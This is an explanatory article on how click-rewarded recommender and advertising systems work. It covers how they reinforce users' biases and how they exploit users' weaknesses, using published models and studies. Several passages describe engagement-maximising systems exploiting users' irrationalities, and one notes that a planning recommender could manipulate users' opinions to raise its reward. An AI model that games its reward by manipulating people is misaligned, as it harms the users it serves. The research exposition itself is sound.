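# How algorithms rewarded by clicks reinforce bias and find susceptible users

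## How a feed learns from clicks

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the next video on TikTok, or the products on a shop's front page. Most large ones learn from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and purchases. Engineers turn that behaviour into a number, called a reward, and train the system to maximise it. Advertising systems work in much the same way, and some developers train chat assistants on users' approval.

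Critics make two claims about systems that learn from clicks. The first is that they drift toward content that confirms what people already believe, including their prejudices and errors of reasoning, because people click on it. The second is that they find susceptible users, people who are affected more than most by a particular kind of content, in a way that can harm them. Critics say the systems pick these people out from hundreds of millions of accounts without any employee asking for them. How plausible either claim is depends a good deal on how ranking works.

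Ranked feeds operate at enormous scale. Meta's apps (Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp) averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. Some of those people only send messages, so fewer see a ranked feed. TikTok passed 2 billion monthly users early in the year, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in CnTechPost's *TikTok monthly active users top 2 billion for first time in Q1* (2026). YouTube's public figures measure different things. Its short videos, called Shorts, get 200 billion views a day (YouTube, 2026), and more than 1.7 billion people watched World Cup videos on the site during the tournament, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

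High view counts extend a feed's reach and also help it learn small differences between videos. By a common statistical rule of thumb, it takes roughly 760,000 viewings of each video to distinguish one that 5.0% of viewers like from one that 5.1% like. YouTube Shorts serves that many in under a second.

### From candidates to a ranked page

X, formerly Twitter, has published an unusually full account of its main feed, called For You. The first release came on 20 January 2026, by the dating in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the notes to a later release, of 15 May, X (2026) describes the following steps, which run each time a user opens the feed:

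1. The system fetches the user's recent engagement and some background, such as the list of accounts the user follows.
2. It gathers candidates from two places: recent posts by those accounts, and posts from everyone else that a similarity search turns up.
3. It drops duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and anything the user has already seen.
4. For each remaining post, a neural network predicts the chance that this user will take each of fifteen actions. Liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching and lingering are among them, and so are pressing "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting.
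5. It multiplies each chance by a weight, positive for the welcome actions and negative for the hostile ones, and adds up the results. It then lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow.
6. It sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones. A last filter takes out spam, deleted posts and gore.

The heart of this is step 5, which comes to a one-line formula:

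score = Σ (weight of action × predicted chance of action)

A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose a feed has three candidate posts for one user and counts only three actions. A like has a weight of 1, a reply 10, and "not interested" −20.

| Post | Chance of like | Chance of reply | Chance of "not interested" | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarrel about a new bus lane | 6% | 8% | 1% | 0.06 + 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.66 |
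| A friend's holiday photos | 20% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.38 |
| Explainer on the new bus timetable | 10% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.16 |

The quarrel goes to the top, although the user is less likely to like it than either of the other posts and more likely to reject it. Now let an engineer cut the weight of a reply from 10 to 2. The photos score 0.22, the explainer 0.08 and the quarrel 0.02, so the quarrel drops from first place to last. Neither the user nor the posts have changed. (The quarrel and the photos swap places when the weight of a reply is about 5.3.)

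X's notes do not give the real weights, but the company's earlier release, in 2023, gives an idea of the proportions. NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* cites a file in that release which, at face value, made a reply count as much as 27 retweets and a like as much as half a retweet. Those figures are out of date, since platforms change their weights often and Twitter had already updated the file by the time of Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. That analysis also found a high weight on negative feedback, so users could improve their feeds somewhat by pressing "not interested".

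The weights only partly determine a ranking. X says it has removed every hand-written rule about which features make a post relevant and now relies on a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chat assistants, to judge relevance. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, objects that earlier versions of the code contained visible preferences, for instance for Elon Musk's posts, whereas any preferences are now inside the trained model and cannot be found by reading the code.

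As a user scrolls through the feed, the platform records what they do, and those records become training data for the next version of the model. The system's choices therefore shape the behaviour it later learns from, a cycle known as a feedback loop. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes several models working together, with both the models and their inputs changing frequently as the system learns.

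In a pipeline like X's, training makes the network's predictions more accurate. If it gives a post an 8% chance of a reply, about 8 in 100 such users should reply. Accuracy alone doesn't favour any kind of content. The sorting step selects for engagement by filling the screen with the posts whose predictions have the highest weighted sum. A more accurate model finds those posts more reliably, whatever they contain.

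Companies know that engagement is an imperfect measure of what users value. Meta wrote in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) that no single prediction perfectly measures a post's value to a user, and that it combines many predictions, including some based on surveys. It weights the survey-based predictions and adds them to the others.

### Advertisements

Advertising accounted for $59.4 billion of the $60.8 billion in revenue that Meta (2026) reported for the second quarter of the year. Here the platform holds an auction for each opening on the screen, and the highest bid does not necessarily win. Instagram tells its users that models compute a "total value score" for each advertisement from the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate and a quality score, and that the highest total wins. The marketing agency Power Digital gives the usual form of the sum:

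total value = bid × estimated action rate + relevance and quality

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of "a particular person's likelihood of taking the advertiser's desired action", according to a Facebook explanation quoted by Social Media Today. Its models base the prediction on behaviour on and off Facebook, the content of the advertisement, the time of day and other factors. The advertiser chooses the action, such as a website visit or a purchase.

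Leaving quality aside, suppose a mattress shop bids $20 for a purchase and a game company bids $4 for an installation. If a user has a 0.5% chance of buying the mattress and a 3% chance of installing the game, the mattress ad is worth 10 cents and the game ad 12, so the game ad wins. For someone who has just moved house, the chances might be 2% and 1%. The mattress ad is then worth 40 cents and the game ad 4, so the mattress ad wins, even though nobody at the shop asked to reach people who have just moved.

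Advertisers can target an audience by age, location or interests, but that audience may contain millions of people, and the auction determines which of them see the advertisement. Search advertising works in a similar way. Google's *About Ad Rank* lists the bid and the expected clickthrough rate among the factors in a score that the company recalculates for every search.

An advertising auction uses a formula of the same form as a feed's, but the weight is a price. Employees decide how many points a reply earns in a feed, while in an auction the advertiser states in dollars what an action is worth. Multiplying that bid by the probability of the action gives roughly the money the platform can expect from showing the advertisement. Revenue is therefore part of the reward itself, whereas in an organic feed (the part without advertisements) it enters indirectly, because people who stay longer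 see more advertisements. Meta delivered 14% more advertisements than a year earlier at an average price 12% higher, which together increased its advertising revenue by 27%.

### Learning by trying, with and without a plan

A system that learns from its own choices gets data only on what it showed. Suppose it has shown cooking videos to a certain kind of user 1,000 times and got 50 clicks, and chess videos 10 times and got none. Cooking looks better, with a click rate of 5%, but if the true rate for chess were 8%, ten showings would still produce no clicks 43% of the time. A system that always picks the topic with the higher click rate so far would drop chess and never get the data to correct the mistake.

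The remedy is exploration, in which the system occasionally shows something other than its current best guess to learn from the result. One simple rule is to pick an item at random one time in a hundred. Each random choice probably reduces engagement slightly, and at a million showings a day the rule yields 10,000 small experiments. No such step appears in X's notes, though a constantly changing feed will produce some variety by accident.

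A contextual bandit is a learner built around this trade-off. It picks one item at a time based on what it has on record about the user (the context), sees the reward, and updates its estimates. The name comes from the gambler's problem of choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown odds. A contextual bandit may give up a click now to improve its estimates, but it is myopic, meaning that it counts only the immediate reward of each choice and ignores how today's item might affect the same user tomorrow.

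Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, includes methods that do plan. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out how researchers apply it to media. There is a state, which might hold a user's clicks in each category of content over the last hour, the last six hours and the last day. An action is a recommendation. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. The reward usually comes from clicks or likes, and a discount factor, written γ, fixes how much future rewards count. The learner tries to maximise

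r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step, and so on. With γ at 0 only the present counts and the learner is myopic. With γ at 0.9 its horizon, the stretch of future that makes much difference to the total, is around ten steps.

Suppose a system must choose between a one-off clip and the first episode of a serial. The clip has a 10% chance of a click and leaves the user's chance of clicking at each later step at 10%. The episode has only a 6% chance now but raises the chance at every later step to 12%. A myopic learner compares 0.10 with 0.06 and shows the clip. With γ at 0.9 and no end date, the clip is worth 1.00 and the episode 0.06 + 9 × 0.12 = 1.14, so a planner shows the episode. The planner prefers the episode whenever γ is above two thirds. A serial is fairly harmless, but by the same arithmetic a planner would favour a recommendation that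 made users easier to please by changing their opinions, a possibility that worries Kasirzadeh and Evans.

They write that large platforms, including Facebook, have begun using reinforcement learning in their recommenders, and that research on news and social media has found more engagement with it than with bandits or "static" models. It is hard to tell from outside how much any current feed plans ahead. The ranking formula X describes looks myopic because it scores each post by adding up predicted responses to that post alone. But one of the fifteen actions it predicts is following the author, which brings the user more posts later. And if employees choose the weights by testing which settings bring people back next month, the company and its software together are optimizing over a longer period than the formula does alone.

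### Predicting for a near-stranger

The system can predict a great deal about a new user from only two clicks, because many other people have clicked on the same two things and then on others. Suppose 50,000 earlier users opened both a sourdough recipe and a review of cast-iron pans, and 6,000 of them (12%) went on to watch a video about sharpening knives. If the rate among all users is 1%, the system has good reason to recommend the video to a new user who opened the same two pages, even if that user has never shown any interest in knives.

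Large systems rarely count matches one by one like this. X's similarity search uses a two-tower model, in which one network turns a user's history and features into an embedding, a list of numbers, and another network does the same for every post. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. A higher total means a more likely match. With lists of just two numbers, a user at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.74 with a post at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 with a post at (0.1, 0.9). The small demonstration model that X released uses lists of 256 numbers. Training adjusts the numbers until users' embeddings are close to those of the posts they engaged with. People with similar histories therefore get similar embeddings, and what the system learns from one of them changes its predictions for the others.

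Meta says an Instagram post will also appear higher in a person's feed if many people respond well to it or to similar content. For someone with no history, a system has to start from these overall reactions and whatever other information it has. X lists the user's IP address, followed topics and "starter packs", which are ready-made sets of accounts to follow, among the information it uses.

A feed can learn from clicks without understanding people. X runs separate classifiers to categorize posts and catch spam, but its ranking is based on patterns in who engaged with what. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their records are identical, so the system makes the same prediction for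 both when it offers them an article on federal politics, even though Alice is more likely to open it. If only Alice opens it, their records will differ, and the system will start making different predictions for them without any information about why either of them clicked.

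## What a click reveals about a person: values and weaknesses

Alice and Bob clicked on the same articles for different reasons, which their records didn't show. One person's clicks can be just as ambiguous. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest might be hoping the host will take it away.

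Economists call the preferences they infer from people's choices revealed preferences, and the ones people report when asked stated preferences. Ranking by clicks relies on revealed preferences, largely because clicks are more plentiful than survey answers. Netflix started with stated preferences. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) describes how the company ran a contest based on customers' DVD ratings but found that data on their behaviour served its business better. Netflix built its recommendations around engagement and eventually retention, meaning whether customers stay.

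Stated preferences can mislead too. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, report that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. Clicks tend to mislead in the opposite way, by showing what people give in to and missing what they aspire to. Someone may open every headline about a forgotten star of the 1990s and still wish not to be the sort of person who does. *Recommended Selves* (2026), which takes this example from Schuster and Lazar, calls such a wish a second-order preference, meaning a preference about one's own preferences, and argues that behavioural data cannot reveal it.

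### One record, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with three symbols:

- R stands for the person's values, as a function that scores each action in each situation.
- p is the planner, the decision process that turns those values into actions, with all its biases and impulses.
- π is the policy, or what the person does in each situation.

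A person's decision process p, applied to their values R, gives their behaviour π, so p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any values, some decision process links the two. The party guest may value chips and choose well, hate chips and always choose what they want least, or value nothing and eat by reflex. All three accounts predict the same handful of chips. Watching the guest at more parties wouldn't show which is right, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the guest would do in every situation.

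Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the silly accounts, because they are among the simplest. "This person always does exactly what they value most" takes very little to write down. A realistic account has to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for a box of chocolates, and why the effect is weaker for wine. For any realistic account, there is also another of about the same complexity that reverses both the values and the decision process, and so gets everything the person wants backwards.

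Gorman and Armstrong put the result as an inequality:

H(R, p) > H(π)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty, or equivalently how much one learns by finding out the answer. The left side is the uncertainty about a person's values and decision process together, and the right side is the uncertainty about their behaviour. Suppose someone either likes or dislikes a video, and either acts on that feeling or against it, with all four combinations equally likely. Finding out both facts yields two bits of information, but seeing whether the person watches the video yields only one. If they do watch, it is equally likely that they like the video and acted on that feeling or that they dislike it and acted against that feeling.

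To infer what people value from what they do, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about what people value or what counts as a sensible choice that does not come from the behaviour itself. For example, if the observer assumes that people act on their likes nine times in ten, a viewing means a 90% chance that the person likes the video. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, for instance that someone who is red in the face and shouting is not having a good time. So the theorem doesn't rule out learning what people value, provided that somebody supplies the assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann say revealed preference is often an acceptable approximation.

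Anwar and colleagues make the fairly modest assumption that people give more weight to an item's lasting value when they rate it than when they choose it. Say a documentary scores 8 for lasting value and 2 for instant appeal, and a gossip clip scores 3 and 9. If a user gives lasting value 30% of the weight when choosing, and instant appeal the rest, the clip wins by 7.2 to 3.8. If the same user gives lasting value 70% when rating, the documentary wins by 6.2 to 4.8. A system with data on both choices and ratings can begin to distinguish lasting value from instant appeal.

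A feed trained only to predict clicks doesn't need to distinguish a person's values from their weaknesses. It only needs a model of how the person behaves (π), and a click that comes from a weakness counts as much as any other.

Quick choices probably contain more error than slow ones. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that records of behaviour, especially very large ones, disproportionately capture fast, emotional reactions. *Automating Automaticity*, by Agan, Davenport and colleagues, provides some experimental support. In their lab study, people favoured their own group more strongly when randomly assigned to choose in a rush. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, an algorithm trained on the rushed choices was more biased against other groups than one trained on unhurried choices, and the bias was easier to detect in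 the algorithm's rankings than in the participants' own responses.

The same researchers audited two Facebook systems. In News Feed, where people react to posts fairly automatically, they found that white users were less likely to see posts by their Black friends. They detected no such bias in People You May Know, where users choose friends more deliberately. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the lab study is better evidence that haste matters.

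### A simulated video recommender

Gorman and Armstrong built a simulation to find out what a click-maximiser does with knowledge of people's values and weaknesses. An app offers each user one video a day, from a fresh set of 1,000 randomly generated ones. Every video has ten features, each with a value between 0 and 1. Five concern preferences, such as genre, storyline and characters. The other five concern irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers and listicles. Each user has ten corresponding numbers for how much they enjoy each quality and how susceptible they are to each trick. The chance that the user watches a video to the end is

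exp(−ΔR² − Δp²)

where ΔR is the distance between user and video on the five preference features, and Δp the distance on the five irrationality features. (To get the squared distance, square the five differences and add them up.) A perfect match on everything makes a full viewing certain.

The app is a contextual bandit that gets a reward of 1 if the user finishes a video and 0 otherwise. It never explores, and always picks the video it estimates the user is most likely to finish. To make the estimate, it generates a thousand imaginary users, gives more weight to those who fit the viewing record so far, and averages their chances of finishing the video.

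Only the preference features benefit the user. Gorman and Armstrong set the value of watching a video at 10 − 100ΔR² and the value of doing something else at 0, so a video is worth the user's time only if ΔR² is below 0.1.

In an invented example, an app chooses between two videos for a user. A documentary suits the user's tastes well (ΔR² = 0.03) but matches their weaknesses poorly (Δp² = 0.70). The user has a 48% chance of finishing it and gains 7 points if they do. A cliff-hanger serial suits their tastes less well (ΔR² = 0.13) but matches their weaknesses much better (Δp² = 0.13). The user has a 77% chance of finishing it and loses 3 points if they do. If the app is rewarded for full viewings, it picks the serial because the user is more likely to finish it.

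The averages over 150 simulated users are similar to this example. A click-maximiser with all ten of the user's numbers gets about 77% of its videos watched and leaves users at about −2.4. A system with the same information that always serves the user's preferences gets about 46% watched and leaves users at about +3. An app that starts with no information gets below 40% watched at first and improves with experience. In one variant, the app receives one of the user's ten numbers each time the user turns down a video, and it soon does about as well as the fully informed click-maximiser.

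Of two other versions of the app, one starts with only the user's preferences and the other with only the user's irrationalities. They are equally good at getting videos watched, but the one that starts with irrationalities does the most harm early on. It can match videos to a new user's weaknesses immediately, but it has no data on their tastes, so it picks a video in the middle of the range. By the model's formulas, a user who finishes such a video loses about 30 points on average, ten times the loss from the serial. As viewing records build up, the app matches the user's tastes better, because that also raises the chance of a viewing, and the harm shrinks.

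An app that starts out knowing the user's preferences develops in the opposite way. At first it has to offer things the user likes, since it has no better way to get a video watched, and its choices get worse for the user as it learns which tricks work. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for a system to learn human values directly than to learn biases and deduce values from behaviour. In their model, though, this mostly delays the harm, because the app learns the user's biases from ordinary viewing records, and all the click-maximisers drift toward −2.4.

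How much of this carries over to real feeds depends on the model's assumptions. In the model, tricks and tastes have equal power over viewing and vary independently from video to video. If tricks had no power, the most watchable video would also be the best one for the user, and nobody has measured where real feeds lie between these two cases. Real stories may also be both gripping and good. On the other hand, a successful trick in the model does no harm beyond wasting the user's time, while Gorman and Armstrong note that exploitation can do damage of its own, for instance by distorting what people want.

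The price of the user's time matters even more. The 10 in the value formula is the authors' choice and does not come from data. The published averages are enough to work out roughly what other numbers would have given:

| Points for a perfectly matched video | Click-maximiser | System serving preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (Gorman and Armstrong's choice) | −2.4 | +3.0 |
| 15 | +1.5 | +5.3 |
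| 30 | +13.0 | +12.2 |

A high number means the user has little better to do. Above about 13, the click-maximiser leaves users better off than if they had never opened the app. Above about 27, it leaves them better off than the system that serves their preferences does, because they watch more videos. The simulation shows that a system with full information about people's values and weaknesses can hurt them by maximising viewings, but whether it does, and by how much, depends on the number assumed.

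Gorman and Armstrong's users also come back every day, however badly the app has served them.

### Longer sessions, smaller benefit

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the platform wants to make users happy but observes only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side, called system 1, and a deliberate side, called system 2. The deliberate side decides whether to open the app. After that, whenever an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user automatically moves on to the next one. The deliberate side gets a chance to leave only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive side.

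Four numbers describe the situation. While the deliberate side is still interested, an item is worth v to it on average, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth W. After each item, the deliberate side still wants more with probability q. An item hooks the impulsive side with probability m (p in the paper), which Kleinberg and colleagues call the item's moreishness.

On average the user gets 1/(1 − q) items that the deliberate side wants, each with a net value of v − W. Then the user would like to stop but stays for another m/(1 − m) items, each of which costs W. This gives

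benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

A user whose expected benefit is negative stays away. With v at 3, W at 1 and q at 0.5, here is what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish:

| Moreishness (m) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

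Anyone tracking session length would see it improve steadily and then suddenly collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a heavy user who one day announces that they are deleting their account. But better content can produce the same six-item sessions, so session length alone can't distinguish the two cases. If m stays at 0 and q rises to five sixths, sessions also last six items and the benefit is 12.

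Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, it must either tempt the user more strongly to keep going, or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less per item, or both. An example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

Making content more moreish can increase its benefit, up to a point. If more moreish items are also more enjoyable, so that v is 3 + 2m, the benefit rises from 4 to 5 as m goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls. A platform that maximises session length would raise m to about 0.88, where the benefit has fallen to zero. If no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

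This model also makes a normative assumption by treating the deliberate side's judgement as what the person really wants. That seems reasonable for the chips, but less obviously so for someone who enjoys an hour of silly videos and regrets it only because they feel they should.

Users can try to steer a feed by ignoring content that tempts them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) finds, in an extension of its model, that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. If the content they prefer is worth 10, the tempting content is worth 8, and other users' habits pull the feed toward the tempting content, they need to look more than five steps ahead.

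### Whether the wish for long-term custom protects users

A company that hopes to keep its customers for years seems to have good reason to serve their real preferences. Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge in a footnote that a company that caters to revealed preferences can lose satisfied customers, damage its reputation and face lawsuits.

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, however, being able to leave protects users only weakly, because they stay as long as they expect any benefit at all. The platform therefore can't make them worse off on average than they would be without it. But in the cases above, the content that produces the longest sessions leaves them with exactly zero benefit.

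That platform considers only session length. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models a company that plans for the long term. Each item brings in some revenue and makes the user more or less satisfied. Accumulated satisfaction determines the chance that the user engages at the next step. Users who have drifted away are less likely to engage than active users, and the size of this reduction is called friction. The company maximises its revenue over time, giving less weight to later revenue.

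Such a company will give up some immediate revenue to satisfy its users if they are valuable enough and if small changes in satisfaction have a large effect on whether they stay. So the objection is partly right. But Calvano and colleagues also find that the company may treat users worse when it is easier for them to return. In one of their examples, a moderately satisfied user has a 60% chance of continuing at each step and an enthusiastic one a 99% chance, and revenue loses 10% of its value per step. Suppose every use earns $1:

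| | Moderately satisfied user | Enthusiastic user | Gain from winning enthusiasm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users who leave never return | $2.17 | $9.17 | $7.00 |
| Users who leave return as readily as active users continue | $6.40 | $9.91 | $3.51 |

When lapsed users come back easily, the company has about half as much to gain by delighting them. Push notifications, which Calvano and colleagues mention as a way of making it easier to return, could weaken the company's incentive to please users. The effect appears only when users are already fairly likely to stay.

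A company that served only its users' considered preferences might lose them to a rival that didn't. Anwar and colleagues point out that people choose between an app and everything else they could be doing, and that a tempting alternative can draw them away from a more rewarding one. They cite the creator of the language app Duolingo, who has spoken about making learning as addictive as social media to compete with it.

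The company modelled by Calvano and colleagues also has data on how each item affects satisfaction, which real companies usually have to infer from behaviour such as return visits. Someone may come back out of habit, or because a friend sent a video, which Kleinberg and colleagues note can bring people in without a deliberate decision to visit. Still, visits provide information that session lengths don't. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, its content is probably moreish.

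Personalised ranking seems to give many people something they want. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues found that consumers benefited substantially from personalised rankings, compared with showing everyone the same bestsellers, though some people gained much more than others. But economists normally estimate such gains from what people choose, so a purchase that someone later regretted could still count as a gain.

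## How ranking by clicks drifts toward content that confirms biases

Bias reinforcement occurs when a user sees more content that fits a prejudice or reasoning error they already have, and that content sustains or strengthens it. A ranking system can increase the user's exposure without reinforcing the bias, since someone can scroll past many slanted posts without being influenced by them.

Several related terms mean something different. Popularity bias is when a system favours items that are already popular, such as a hit song, more than their appeal to the user would justify. A filter bubble, a phrase Eli Pariser introduced in 2011, is a narrow selection of content. A gardener whose feed shows only gardening is in a filter bubble, even though no prejudice is involved. Statistical bias is when a model's predictions are consistently too high or too low, for instance if it gives posts an 8%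 chance of a reply when only 5% of users reply. A model without statistical bias can still reinforce prejudices, and may do so more effectively, because it correctly predicts which prejudiced headline someone will click.

Several habits of mind bring such content more clicks. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and believe what fits one's existing views, so drivers who already think cyclists ignore red lights click on a story about cyclists doing so. People also notice threats and outrages quickly, which draws clicks to a post about a stranger seen near a school. And claims seem truer when people have heard them often, so a post saying that sugar makes children hyperactive gets likes from parents who have heard this many times.

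### Two articles about burglary

Suppose a local news app has two articles. One reports that burglaries fell last year, and 5% of the people who see it click. The other describes a spree of break-ins, and 6% click, because many readers already believe that crime is rising. The app starts by showing both equally often. After each round, it reallocates showings in proportion to clicks. Every round multiplies the ratio between the two articles by 1.2, so after n rounds

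spree's share of showings = 1.2ⁿ / (1 + 1.2ⁿ)

| Rounds | Spree's share of showings | Click rate for both articles together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 5.50% |
| 1 | 55% | 5.55% |
| 5 | 71% | 5.71% |
| 10 | 86% | 5.86% |
| 20 | 97% | 5.97% |

The app gains less than half a percentage point in clicks, and the article about falling burglaries almost disappears, even though no reader has changed their mind and nobody at the app prefers crime stories. The effect is stronger in a feed that shows only the top-ranked posts. Once that feed reliably predicts more clicks for the article about the spree, it shows that article every time there is room for only one of the two.

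Ranking by clicks drifts toward content that confirms biases only where that content gets more clicks. The arithmetic would be the same if the extra clicks came from better writing.

In practice, several things stop the drift before it reaches 97%. News goes stale, and X's feed drops posts that are old or that the user has already seen, so a single article rarely lasts twenty rounds. Readers also get bored, and if the spree article's click rate falls to 5%, its share stops growing. If the app explores by splitting a tenth of its showings evenly between the two articles, the spree article's share levels off at about 77%. Moderators can also remove or demote a post, though a truthful report of a burglary breaks no rules.

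Companies may have a reason to make their recommendations less accurate. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a theoretical model in which highly accurate recommendations become dull over time, and a little randomness tends to leave users more satisfied.

New posts replace old ones, but this slows the drift less than it seems to, because the system also learns which kinds of posts get clicks. Clicks on a post about a break-in this week give a post about another break-in an advantage next week.

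### When interests feed on themselves

The readers in this example have fixed tastes, whereas *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) allows tastes to change. It distinguishes the "echo chamber", which is the effect of repeated exposure on a user's interest, from the "filter bubble", which is the system's limited selection.

In their model, a user's interest in an item is a number, μ, which is high if the user likes the item and negative if they don't. They call interest degenerate if it strays without limit from where it started. Two theorems cover an item that the system goes on showing forever:

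- **Weak degeneracy.** Suppose there is a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising, and below which it always has some chance of falling. Then, roughly speaking, it will sooner or later stray beyond any bound, though it may come back.
- **Strong degeneracy.** Suppose also that each change is limited in size, and that very high interest rises on average by at least some fixed amount while very low interest falls. Then it runs off to one extreme and stays there.

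Even interest that keeps drifting back toward neutral can meet the conditions for weak degeneracy, because given unlimited time it will wander arbitrarily far. Only strong degeneracy describes a drift that anyone is likely to notice.

Jiang and colleagues also ran simulations, mostly with 100 items, in which the system shows five at a time. A user whose interest in an item is μ clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% at neutral interest. A click changes interest by a small amount δ, and passing over the item changes it by −δ. If δ is 0.01 and interest is 0.5, the user clicks 62% of the time, so each showing raises interest by about 0.0024 on average. At an interest of −0.5, each showing lowers interest by the same amount on average.

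The researchers compared five systems over 5,000 steps. Choosing items at random changed the user's interests most slowly. Two bandits, which had to learn from clicks, changed them faster, and a system with exact knowledge of the user's interests was faster still. The fastest system ranked items by δ, how strongly each item reinforced itself. Under every system except random choice, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items.

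Better predictions therefore sped up the drift, and so did a little exploration. When Jiang and colleagues added a small amount of noise to the system with exact knowledge, it found items that reinforced themselves more strongly. More noise slowed the drift. The best remedy combined continual exploration with a pool of items that grew at a steady rate, so that the system never had to show the same item endlessly.

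The simulation differs from a real feed in important ways. Someone who clicks on 5% of what they see skips nineteen items for each one they open. At that click rate, the simulation's rule would make an item with a positive δ lose appeal instead of gaining it. The simulation also treats items as independent. If a new conspiracy video can build on the interest an old one aroused, a growing pool of items is less of a remedy. Nobody observes interests directly, as Jiang and colleagues point out, so it's hard to check which items, if any, behave as the simulation assumes.

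### Hasty choices as training data

A small bias in people's choices can become a larger one in a ranking. In a lab study of hurried and unhurried choices by Agan and colleagues, 981 people each chose four films from a list of recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned names to the recommendations to signal the recommender's race and gender. People chose recommendations from their own group more often than others, by 3.1 percentage points when hurried and 1.4 when not. An algorithm trained on the hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher on average, while one trained on the unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

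The researchers repeated the experiment with 753 white men, whose choices showed no statistically significant favouritism at either speed. The algorithms still favoured their group, by 3.3 places after training on hurried choices and 1.9 after training on unhurried ones.

This can happen because sorting ignores the size of the gap between predictions. Suppose people choose 19% of the films recommended by their own group and 18% of other films, and the algorithm has no other information. It predicts those rates, so it ranks every own-group film above every other film. Averaging over thousands of choices also removes much of the noise that hides such a small gap in people's behaviour.

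The repeat experiment is weaker evidence that haste causes the bias, since the hurried men's choices were no more biased than those of the unhurried men. But it suggests that checking users for prejudice isn't enough to show that an algorithm trained on their clicks is unbiased.

In the same team's audit of Facebook's News Feed, posts by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher than posts the user was equally keen to see from other friends. In India, where the team compared Hindus and Muslims, the gap was 1.11 places.

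### Extreme views and frequent sharing

A user's clicks also affect what other people see. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) model a platform where people look for news about something uncertain, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. People's impressions of the truth and the signals in news items both scatter around the truth in a bell curve. Before clicking, people can see only which side an item is on. Most prefer items on their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top.

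After reading an item, some people "highlight" it, for instance by liking or sharing it. They do so only if it is within half a standard deviation of their own view. (The standard deviation measures spread; in a bell curve, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.)

The crucial assumption is that people with extreme views are more willing to highlight things. In the simplest version of the formula, someone z standard deviations from the middle is willing with probability

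1 − exp(−z²/2)

which is 12% at half a standard deviation, 39% at one and 86% at two.

The platform ranks items by points. A click earns one point, and a highlight earns η more. If readers choose their own side 60% of the time, the model's formulas imply that about 1.5% of the people who click on a perfectly accurate item highlight it, compared with about 10% for an item one standard deviation from the truth. A click is worth one point to either item when η is 0, but when η is 100, the average click is worth 2.5 points to the accurate item and about 11 to the slanted one. The slanted item therefore rises in the ranking, where moderates see it and click on it too.

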